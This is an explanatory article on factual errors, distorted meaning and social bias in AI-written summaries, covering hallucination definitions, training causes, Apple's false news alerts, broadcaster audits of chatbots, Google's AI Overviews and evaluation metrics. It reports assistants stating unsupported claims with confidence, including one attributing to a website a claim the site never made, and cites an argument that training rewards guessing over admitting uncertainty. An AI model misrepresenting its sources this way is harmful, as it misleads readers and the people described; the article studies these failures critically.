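# Factual errors, distorted meaning and social bias in machine-written summaries

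## What summarizers do and what can go wrong

Automatic text summarization uses software to produce a shorter version of a text that keeps its main ideas. Such software condenses meetings, email threads, product reviews, scientific papers, patient records and the notifications on a phone's lock screen. The input is called the source, and it can be a single document or several hundred.

### Copying and rewriting

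An extractive summarizer copies selected sentences from the source unchanged, while an abstractive summarizer writes new ones. Both kinds remain in use. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies from 2019 to mid-2024, of which 17 used abstractive methods and 7 used extractive ones.

Copying sentences from the source gives some protection against error. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) described extractive summaries as largely faithful to their sources and found that factual errors became more frequent as systems reworded more. But copied sentences can also mislead, as *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) discusses. For example, an article might open with "The mayor met the contractor", introduce a third man ten lines later, and continue, "He later pleaded guilty to fraud." Although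 every word would come from the article, a summary made of the first and last of those sentences would imply that the mayor or the contractor had pleaded guilty.

Most abstractive summarizers today are large language models, neural networks that have learned from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Aralikatte, Narayan and colleagues (2021), in *Focus Attention*, slightly expanded, that probability is

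*p*(*yₜ* | *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*, *X*; *θ*)

Here *yₜ* is the next token, *y₁* to *yₜ₋₁* are the summary's tokens so far, *X* is the source, and *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The system picks a token, usually a probable one, adds it to the summary and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

Each token therefore depends on the source, the half-written sentence, and whatever the parameters retain from training. The formula doesn't require the next token to follow from *X*, and Aralikatte and colleagues warn that the general language patterns a model has learned can outweigh the source.

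*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) gives an example of this effect. A BBC article about asylum seekers referred to a speaker only as "Mr Juncker", but BART, a summarization model of that time, wrote "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added title and first name are correct, and they came from training. To separate the influence of training from that of the source, the researchers computed the probability of each name with and without the source. They reasoned that a name is more likely to be a mistake if the source hardly changes its probability.

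### Faithful, factual and hallucinated

A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the source contains it. Content that the source does not support is a hallucination. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere. A paraphrase, or anything a reader could infer from the source, counts as neither. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, makes a similar distinction between intrinsic content that contradicts the source and extrinsic content that goes beyond it.

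Here is an invented source: "An amateur astronomer in Leeds photographed Saturn on Saturday through a telescope she built herself. In June she will give the telescope to a local school."

| Summary | Does the source support it? | Is it true? | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| An amateur astronomer photographed Saturn with a home-made telescope that she will give to a school. | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| An amateur astronomer photographed Saturn with a telescope that a local school had lent her. | No, the source contradicts it | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
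| An amateur astronomer photographed Saturn, the sixth planet from the Sun, with a home-made telescope. | Not the part about the sixth planet | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, factual |
| An amateur astronomer photographed Saturn, the largest planet in the solar system, with a home-made telescope. | Not the part about the largest planet | No, Jupiter is larger | Extrinsic hallucination, false |

In the sentence about the borrowed telescope, the astronomer, the telescope and the school all appear in the source, and only the connection between them is wrong. A reader looking for unfamiliar names would miss the error.

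Real output contains all these errors. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of scientific papers, one of the researchers checked 120 machine-written texts and found hallucinations in 22. Some added false information, and others reversed the direction of a finding. Only 3 of the 22 were true additions.

A summary can also be factually correct without being faithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 1998 when the input text lists 2001 as the year Google was founded. The answer is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text. A faithful summary can also be false, since it repeats any mistakes it covers from the original article.

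Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for a summary to add true information that is missing from the source. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on the question, but considered such additions acceptable if they are true and improve the summary. However, over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions not based on the source) that they examined were wrong. A year later Cao and colleagues labeled 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 BART summaries. They marked 441 as unsupported but true, and 421 as unsupported and either false or impossible to confirm. The two results are not directly comparable, because Maynez's team marked whole stretches of text and Cao's marked single items, but an added name was not necessarily an error.

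The argument against allowing a summary to add true facts that aren't in the source is that readers will think they came from it. Someone who reads a summary of a patient's record assumes that every line comes from the record, so a true general fact about the disease would look like an observation about that patient.

The case for it is that good human writers often add context. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a collection of science news, where the instructions invited explanations of technical terms, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the checkers used only the source. Their scores recovered when the checkers also used outside knowledge. Across all five collections and four automatic checking methods that used outside knowledge,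 the human summaries scored higher for accuracy than the models', by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. The instructions for the other four collections forbade additions, so even a true one broke the rules. Whether the astronomer's "sixth planet" is a flaw therefore depends on what the reader asked for.

The meaning of these terms has started to change. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models in general, redefines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data. The remark about the sixth planet would probably not be a hallucination by that definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. A hallucination rate therefore means little without a definition.

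### Four concerns

Factual error is the most familiar problem. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that summarizes notifications produced an alert under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the rest of the alert, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate. That probably made the false part easier to believe.

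Meaning distortion is a change in scope, certainty, emphasis or tone that misleads even when no single statement is plainly false. A blog post on the same affair, Pixel Envy's *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*, gives an example from the blogger's own phone, where the summary of a story about an anti-vaccine lawyer read "vaccine lawyer helps pick health officials". This gives the wrong idea of which side the lawyer is on, though it is arguably not false, since the lawyer's work does concern vaccines. Summaries of conversations can also distort meaning by reporting a speaker's claim as fact, which *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) calls view-point distortion. For example, Tom tells a friend that he has paid the rent, and the summary reads "Tom paid the rent".

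Social bias includes stereotyped or unequal descriptions of people and shifts in political stance. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), AI Forensics tested Apple's model on more than 70,000 short scenarios, each with two people of different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of cases the summary assigned the pronoun to one person, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that when a scenario involved a nurse and a surgeon, the system tended to make the nurse "she" and the surgeon "he". A summary of a debate on rent control would shift the political stance if it spent three sentences on the landlords' objections and half a sentence on the tenants' replies.

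The last concern is abusive language. Suppose someone asks for a summary of 300 comments in a neighborhood group, and one commenter has used a slur for a local family. If the summary repeats the slur without attributing it, one person's abuse reads like a neutral description of the family. It would be worse if the summarizer added an insult that no commenter wrote.

The four problems overlap. Turning the nurse into "she" is both a hallucination and a stereotype. But the lopsided account of the rent debate may contain no unsupported statements, in which case it would pass a check for faithfulness.

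### Who can be harmed

A bad summary most obviously harms readers who believe it and act on it. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who reads a summary of product reviews that favors the positive ones and buys the wrong product. The critical reviewers also lose out because shoppers don't see their experiences, and the same can happen to any group whose statements a summary omits.

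Errors in summaries can also harm the people they describe. Another of Apple's alerts falsely stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. Most cases will be far less public. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* describes how language models in the US and the UK already condense case notes and recorded visits into care records. If such a summary understates what someone needs, that person may get less help and never learn why.

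A false summary can also harm the source's author. The BBC complained to Apple because the false headline appeared in the BBC's name, and its audience has to be able to trust anything that does. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that Apple later restored them.

### What researchers paid attention to

*Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 333 summarization papers from 2020 to 2022 to see how the field treated such problems. The papers came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research. The reviewers and seven hired graduate students recorded each paper's goals, its criteria for a good summary, and anything in it about limitations, ethics or the people involved.

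Nearly 70% of the papers proposed a new system. 41% mentioned the selection of important information as a criterion of quality, 39% mentioned qualities of language such as fluency, and 28% mentioned factuality in some form. The papers hardly ever mentioned bias, although a few earlier studies had already examined fairness to authors from different demographic groups. About 22% of the papers relied entirely on ROUGE and similar scores, which count the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Only 22% considered who might use the system.

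Forty-five of the papers (about 14%) had a section on ethics. Most of these sections dealt with data: access and copyright in 21 papers, privacy in 13, and bias in 11. Seventeen raised factuality, but only six of those described a harm that an error could cause. The harm was misinformation or bad influence through news in four papers, misinformation about company meetings in one, and malpractice by doctors who misread evidence in one. None of the 45 seems to have treated the omission of information as an ethical matter.

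The ethics section in *Focus Attention* is broadly typical of the period, though more careful than many. It has paragraphs on unfaithful text, untrustworthy training data and bias by gender and race. Its only discussion of the consequences of accidental errors is a warning that the text "can be damaging".

The 14% figure is partly due to publishing rules, since some conferences did not yet require a section on ethics or limitations. Those rules don't explain the missing evaluations of bias, because no rule prevented researchers from measuring it.

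Nobody seems to have repeated this count for summarization since, and the closest available evidence is mixed. For *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) extracted ethics statements from language-processing research as a whole. They found 480 in 3,357 articles from 2022 and 1,100 in 4,691 articles from 2023, a rise from about 14% to 23%. Bias was among the most frequent concerns. Yet more than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue, and many statements were disclaimers, such as that annotators had been paid fairly.

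Medical studies look worse. Of the 30 clinical studies Bednarczyk and colleagues reviewed, one analyzed risks to patients and none reported an assessment of bias. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarization studies, cites these gaps.

Specialists now measure bias in summaries. *HALF* (2025) scores Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini for gender bias when they summarize, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tests several families of models for political bias in news summaries. It is much less clear that researchers who study summarization more generally also measure bias. Their field has grown quickly. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues counted 110 papers at major venues in 2020 and 278 in 2025. When they compared human and machine summaries themselves, they asked raters to score informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, but not bias.

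## How factual errors get into a summary

Factual errors in a summary can come from the system's training or from the way it condenses a text. Researchers began to separate these causes around 2020 by studying systems much weaker than today's. Several of their explanations still fit the errors that journalists and auditors find in current products.

### The 2020 experiment

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist who wrote it. They compared four systems trained on most of the collection, using 500 articles left out of the training. Three trained annotators read each article with the journalist's summary and the four machine-written ones, and marked every intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination they found. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word.

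The first system was a pointer-generator, a network that can copy words from the article, and the second was a convolutional network. The other two were Transformers, the design behind today's language models. One was trained only on XSum, and the other started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text.

| Writer | Intrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination | Either kind | Faithful or true |
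|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| Transformer with pretraining | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google Search to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. Of all the pretrained Transformer's summaries, 7.8% added to or contradicted the article but were still true, compared with 2.6% of the pointer-generator's.

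These figures probably understate how many individual additions were true. A summary counted as true only if all three annotators accepted the whole sentence, so a correct date didn't count if the name beside it was wrong. This may partly explain why Cao and colleagues found a higher share.

The journalists' summaries contained unsupported material about as often as the machines' did. The researchers presumed these additions were true and did not check them. Even the journalists' intrinsic hallucinations could be harmless. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them.

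### What training teaches

The figure for journalists is high because XSum uses the sentence that introduced each article on the BBC's website as the "summary" and everything after it as the "article". Introductory sentences often contain names, dates and places that the rest of the story doesn't repeat. A system trained on thousands of such pairs learns to include information that isn't in the article.

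In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced the same effect in another collection, Multi-News, in which each summary covers several articles. They trained the BART model twice, once on the first 800 words of each group of articles and once on the first 500. The human-written summaries stayed the same, so more of them contained facts missing from the 500-word input. Annotators found that the articles supported 66.5% of sampled sentences from the 500-word version, against 73.5% from the 800-word version. The 500-word version also reworded more, which accounts for some of the gap, but 4.5 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

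Large language models learn from far more varied material, so a flaw in one collection of summaries probably matters less to them.

A second cause is the way training scores a system. With the notation from the previous section, and with *y* now standing for the human-written summary, training adjusts the parameters *θ* to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L*(*θ*) = −Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | *y₁*, …, *yₜ₋₁*, *X*; *θ*)

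The formula penalizes the system whenever it gives a low probability to the word the human chose. It has no term for whether the source *X* supports that word, and it treats all words alike. Suppose the human summary reads "The council rejected the plan". A model that divides its probability evenly between "plan" and "proposal" incurs a penalty of log 2, about 0.69. Dividing it evenly between "rejected" and "approved" incurs the same penalty, although "approved" would reverse the meaning. Maynez and colleagues pointed out that a system can score well on this measure and still contradict the article.

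A related incentive may persist in current models. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied chatbots' answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The report cites OpenAI researchers who argue that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The assistants in the study declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website but answered that, according to the website, he had not.

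### Knowledge that overrides the source

Pretraining, the general training a model receives before it is trained for a particular task, reduces some errors and causes others. The pretrained Transformer was the most faithful of the four systems in the 2020 experiment. But a model can also replace what the source states with what it learned in pretraining, and that knowledge goes out of date. BART's description of Jean-Claude Juncker as European Commission President was correct when the article appeared, but it would have been wrong for an article from 2020.

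The EBU study reports many errors of this sort. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died on April 21 and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death. ChatGPT also described Olaf Scholz as the German chancellor after he had left office.

An outdated answer may come from the model's training data or from an old web page that it found. The error probably came from the model when Gemini, answering a question from Radio France, treated Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility several months after he had won. The White House page that Gemini cited had the correct information.

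### Compression and Apple's news alerts

A summary has to leave words out, and some statements become false without them. It may also merge two ideas into one. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of an article about a panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington who "made his debut" in a five-minute live stream. In the most heavily reworded of three machine summaries, the cub was born that day, and the birth lasted five minutes.

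Assistants make similar mistakes with laws and policies. According to the EBU, Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in the UK, when the new law covered only their sale and supply. In another answer, Gemini said US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items", when the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to act against fentanyl trafficking.

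Apple's notification summaries condensed several alerts from one app, each already very short, into a line or two. BBC News reported that in November 2024 the feature combined three New York Times stories into one notification, part of which read "Netanyahu arrested". That part referred to a story about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. By leaving out the word "warrant", the summary reported an arrest that had not happened.

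The false alert about Luigi Mangione followed in December. The summary kept the suspect and the shooting but changed the victim. The output alone does not show why. After more false alerts, Apple withdrew the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. According to 9to5Mac, the version restored in iOS 26 warns users that summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. This general warning does not identify which summaries are wrong.

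### Long and multiple sources

Older systems could read only a limited amount of text and ignored the rest, as the 500-word version of BART did. Current models can read whole books, so this limit matters less. Combining several sources is still a problem, especially when they were written on different days.

"How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" was one of the most troublesome questions in the EBU study. 47% of the answers had a significant fault, not counting problems with citations. Death tolls usually rise for days after an earthquake, so two articles can give different numbers that were each correct when published. A summary that uses the older number matches one of its sources but misinforms the reader. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different times into a single misleading account. In an extreme case, Copilot told the BBC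 that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

### Common types of error

Researchers often sort factual errors by which part of the statement is wrong. Here is an invented source: "On Monday the city council fined Marsh & Co. £40,000 over a scaffold that collapsed in March. The inspector, Ana Reyes, said that the firm had ignored two warnings. Its owner, Lucy Marsh, will appeal."

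| What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity (a person, place or organization) | The city council fined Reyes & Co. £40,000. |
| Number | The city council fined Marsh & Co. £400,000. |
| Relation (who did what to whom, or what caused what) | Ana Reyes ignored two warnings from the firm. |
| Time | The scaffold collapsed on Monday. |
| Reference (what a pronoun or description points to) | Ana Reyes said that the firm had ignored two warnings. She will appeal. |

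The EBU report has examples of most of these. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, though the page it cited named the right speaker. An answer about Elon Musk's supposed Nazi salute misleadingly implied that the controversy had caused him to resign as an adviser to Trump. Another answer stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder case after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, but the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still in progress.

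Errors in numbers can be harder to classify. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, the answer included many figures that appeared in neither of its sources. The journalist could not tell whether they were correct, so the figures were unsupported but not necessarily false.

### Does copying still protect against errors?

Durmus and colleagues found a link between rewording and errors, but the systems they compared had been trained on different datasets, so it was unclear whether rewording caused the errors. Dreyer and colleagues addressed this by varying how much a single model copied.

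They first measured how much each summary reworded its source. They computed the share of the summary's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occurred in the source. A fifth number was the share of the summary's words that appeared in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed. The rewording score was 1 minus the harmonic mean of these five shares, an average that gives extra weight to low values.

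The researchers then discouraged copying while the model wrote. Each run of *n* copied words multiplied a summary's probability by 2 to the power of −*n*²/*h*², where the researchers chose *h*. With *h* = 4, a copied run of four words halves the probability, and a run of eight divides it by 16. A smaller *h* pushes the model harder towards new wording. The researchers could also reverse the formula to reward copying. People judged one randomly chosen sentence from each of 10,200 BART summaries. The researchers call the result factuality, but they measured whether the source supported the sentence.

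| Training collection | Rewording, normal settings | Supported sentences | Rewording, strongest penalty | Supported sentences | Estimated support at 50% rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 17.6% | 91.2% | 70.8% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Multi-News (800 words) | 37.0% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| XSum | 80.8% | 45.3% | 88.3% | 40.7% | 56.7% |

Within every collection, more rewording went with more errors. But at the same level of rewording, the model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles was far more reliable than the one trained on XSum, so training mattered too. The estimate for XSum is slightly less certain than the others, because that model reworded 55.8% even with the strongest reward for copying. The penalty may also exaggerate the effect, since it forces a model away from its usual wording.

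The table also weakens one of the conclusions from the 2020 experiment. Maynez and colleagues argued that systems that failed at one-sentence summaries must also fail at longer ones. The CNN and Daily Mail summaries are longer, yet BART did twice as well on them, because XSum was unusually poor training data.

BART is now an old model, and it is uncertain how steep the trade-off is for current ones. Part of the finding should hold for any system, because an exact copy of a sentence can't misstate it. But a large language model writes a quotation token by token, like any other text, and can change the wording. Of the 1,053 answers in the EBU study that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotes. The figure was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini. In one answer, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions".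 Her words were "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Copying probably still reduces errors in current models, but the text they put in quotation marks isn't always an exact copy.

### Assistants answering from the news

The BBC ran the first of two large tests in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. Owen (2025) reported that the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them to answer questions about the news, using BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then graded the answers.

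Reviewers found significant issues, such as opinion presented as fact, in 51% of AI answers based on news content. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports that the rate ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini. The Hill's *‘Significant inaccuracies’ found in AI-generated news summaries* reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

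The EBU study, published in October 2025, extended the test to 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. The broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025, and journalists graded 2,709 answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant issue. Gemini had the highest rate, at 76%, and the others were between 30% and 37%.

The 45% figure covers sourcing problems as well as false statements. Sourcing was the largest category, with significant issues in 31% of answers, including true statements with a missing or irrelevant link. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate varied only from 18% to 22% across the four assistants, so Gemini's poor overall result came mainly from its citations. The wording of the questions may have contributed. The broadcasters began each one with a request to use their own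 material, and Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster without linking to it.

The rates also depended heavily on the question. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The graders worked for the organizations whose journalism the assistants were using, which may have made them stricter than ordinary readers.

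The BBC's own results suggest some improvement between the two rounds. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a drop to be chance. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of that size. The questions and product versions also changed between rounds. In the second round, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both.

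The EBU said in its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. There seems to have been no full repeat by the summer of 2026. In July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. In August, Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) described other tests in which chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgment.

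### Google's AI Overviews

The best recent evidence on a widely used product concerns AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google places above its search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them from web pages and links to those pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received an overview for 7,583 of them.

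Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims, compared each with the text of the cited pages, and gave it one of five verdicts. Two human annotators checked 100 of these verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. |
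| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. (A cited page gives this time, but for the 2025 ceremony.) |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024. (One page gives 2023, another 2024.) |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. (It loops around without entering orbit.) |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. |

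The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. Petrova (2026) reported this result for the news site PsyPost in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, and correctly described the claims as lacking support from their sources. Such claims can still be true. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even though no cited page mentions it. Cited pages contradicted only about one claim in 38, and in some of those cases the page could be wrong. The researchers didn't check whether the claims were true, so a claim in the first row could also be false if its source was.

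The true rate of unsupported claims may also be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, although about 14% of the citations led there. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also often changed before the researchers saved the pages, which is largely why the pages appeared to support only 48% of claims about climate and weather.

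An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even a low error rate affects many readers. Only 42% of the overviews the researchers could check had support for every claim. The credibility of the cited websites made little difference, which suggests that many errors arise in the writing. The searches were for trending topics, and more than half were about sports, so they were not typical of all Google use.

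Health had the highest share of supported claims of the 19 subject categories, at 94.8%. That figure covers only the claims the overviews made, not information they left out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches, cites an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of overviews omitted basic medical safeguards.

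## How factual errors are measured, and why the figures disagree

Published error rates for machine-written summaries range from about 3% to more than 50%. Differences between models explain some of that range. The rest comes from which articles were summarized, what counted as an error, and how accurately the summaries were checked. Human checking is the most trusted method, but it is slow and expensive, so most large comparisons of models use software.

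### Word overlap

ROUGE, the best-known automatic score, is a poor guide to accuracy because it only counts the words and short phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. Suppose the reference is "The court did not allow the merger" and a system writes "The court did allow the merger". All six of the system's words appear in the seven-word reference. ROUGE-1, which compares single words, takes the harmonic mean of the two shares, 6/6 and 6/7, and gives the sentence 0.92 out of 1. "Judges blocked the merger" is correct but shares only two words with the reference, so it scores 0.36.

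ROUGE also does not use the source article. If the reference summary contains facts that the article lacks, as it often does in XSum, a system scores higher for adding the same facts.

*Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025) surveyed more than 40 studies of how to measure faithfulness. BERTScore, an alternative to ROUGE, compares words by how similarly a language model represents them, so "judges" can partly match "court". It usually matches human ratings better than ROUGE does, but it can rate unfaithful summaries too highly. Most newer methods compare the summary with the source instead of with a reference summary.

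### Entailment scoring

The examples below use a shorter version of the invented Marsh & Co. story: "On Monday the city council fined Marsh & Co. £40,000 over a collapsed scaffold. The firm had ignored two warnings. Its owner, Lucy Marsh, will appeal." A summary gives the fine as £400,000.

An entailment check takes two pieces of text and estimates the probability that anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. The model that does this has usually learned from pairs of single sentences, so it copes badly with a whole article. SummaC, a method from 2022, therefore compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. One version keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

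score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *P*(source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*)

Here *n* is the number of sentences in the summary. None of the three source sentences entails a fine of £400,000, so a good model would give that summary a low score.

Entailment checks have trouble when the evidence is spread out. "Lucy Marsh's firm must pay £40,000" is correct, but it combines two source sentences, neither of which entails it alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that these checks can penalize paraphrases and combined facts, and that they perform worse on long inputs and on kinds of text they weren't trained on. The score also doesn't show how serious an error is.

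Many current detectors are closely related to this method. They take the source and the summary together as input and produce a single consistency score. HHEM, a detector from the American company Vectara, works this way.

### Questions and answers

Another family of checks tests the summary with questions. Software picks a phrase from the summary, such as "£400,000", and writes a question that the phrase answers, such as "How much did the council fine Marsh & Co.?" A second model answers the question from the source and gets "£40,000". The software compares the two answers, repeats this for other phrases, and averages the scores. FEQA, the 2020 system by Durmus and colleagues, scores each pair of answers by the words they share.

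A failed question points to the detail that is wrong, which a single entailment score does not. But a badly written question or a wrong answer from the second model can make the result wrong. "The firm" and "Marsh & Co." share no words, so a simple comparison of the answers would treat them as different. If the questions cover only names and numbers, the check can also miss a wrong verb, such as *threatened* in "the council threatened to fine the firm". Running several models for each summary also takes a lot of computing.

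### Claim by claim

A third approach splits the summary into short claims that each make sense alone, usually with the help of a large language model. It then checks every claim against the source, either with an entailment model or with another language model. The score is the share of claims that the source supports:

*F* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *sᵢ*

where *n* is now the number of claims, and *sᵢ* is 1 if the source supports claim *i* and 0 if it does not.

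The sentence "On Monday the council fined Marsh & Co. £400,000 over a collapsed scaffold" might be split into four claims: the council fined the firm, it did so on Monday, the fine was £400,000, and the reason was a collapsed scaffold. Three of these are supported, so *F*, the share of supported claims, is 0.75. If software split the same sentence into only two claims, one of them unsupported, *F* would be 0.5.

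Splitting a sentence into separate claims can also hide an error. "The scaffold collapsed because the firm ignored two warnings" could become "the scaffold collapsed" and "the firm ignored two warnings". The source supports both claims, but it doesn't state that one event caused the other.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the summary and an instruction, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. It needs no special training and handles paraphrase well. Lamsiyah and colleagues list its drawbacks as cost, reasoning that is hard to inspect, and verdicts that can change with the prompt or from one run to the next.

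A language model's reliability as a judge of summaries also depends on the language they are written in. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, tested judges on summaries of BBC news in eight languages besides English. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge flags (sensitivity) and the share of sound ones it passes (specificity). Guessing gives 50%. With a simple prompt, Qwen3-235B reached 77.9% in Spanish but only 54.7% in Amharic.

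The researchers then had the model score each summary from 1 to 10 on a list of specific questions. A small network, trained only on English examples, turned the scores into a verdict. This raised the average across the eight languages from 70.1% to 74.9% and the Amharic figure to 64.7%, but the Burmese figure fell from 70.2% to 67.7%.

### FaithBench and the hard cases

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, tested how well automatic checks agree with people when errors are hard to spot. They drew on summaries collected by Vectara, where many of them worked, and kept the passages on which five popular error detectors disagreed most. Some were traps, such as a passage that mixes facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. The final set has 750 summaries, with ten models each summarizing the same 75 passages.

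Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked every suspect phrase with one of three labels. "Unwanted" phrases contradict the source or add something that is neither supported nor true. "Benign" phrases clearly lack support in the source, but general knowledge or logic supports them, so a reader would accept or even welcome them. The astronomer's "sixth planet" would be benign. "Questionable" phrases are those on which reasonable people could differ.

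Each summary then took the worst label that any annotator had given it. These are the results for four of the models, all from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

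These articles were the hardest ones, so ordinary articles would give much lower rates. Changing the definition of an error changed both the rates and the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among the ten models when only unwanted content counted as an error, but fell to seventh when benign additions counted too.

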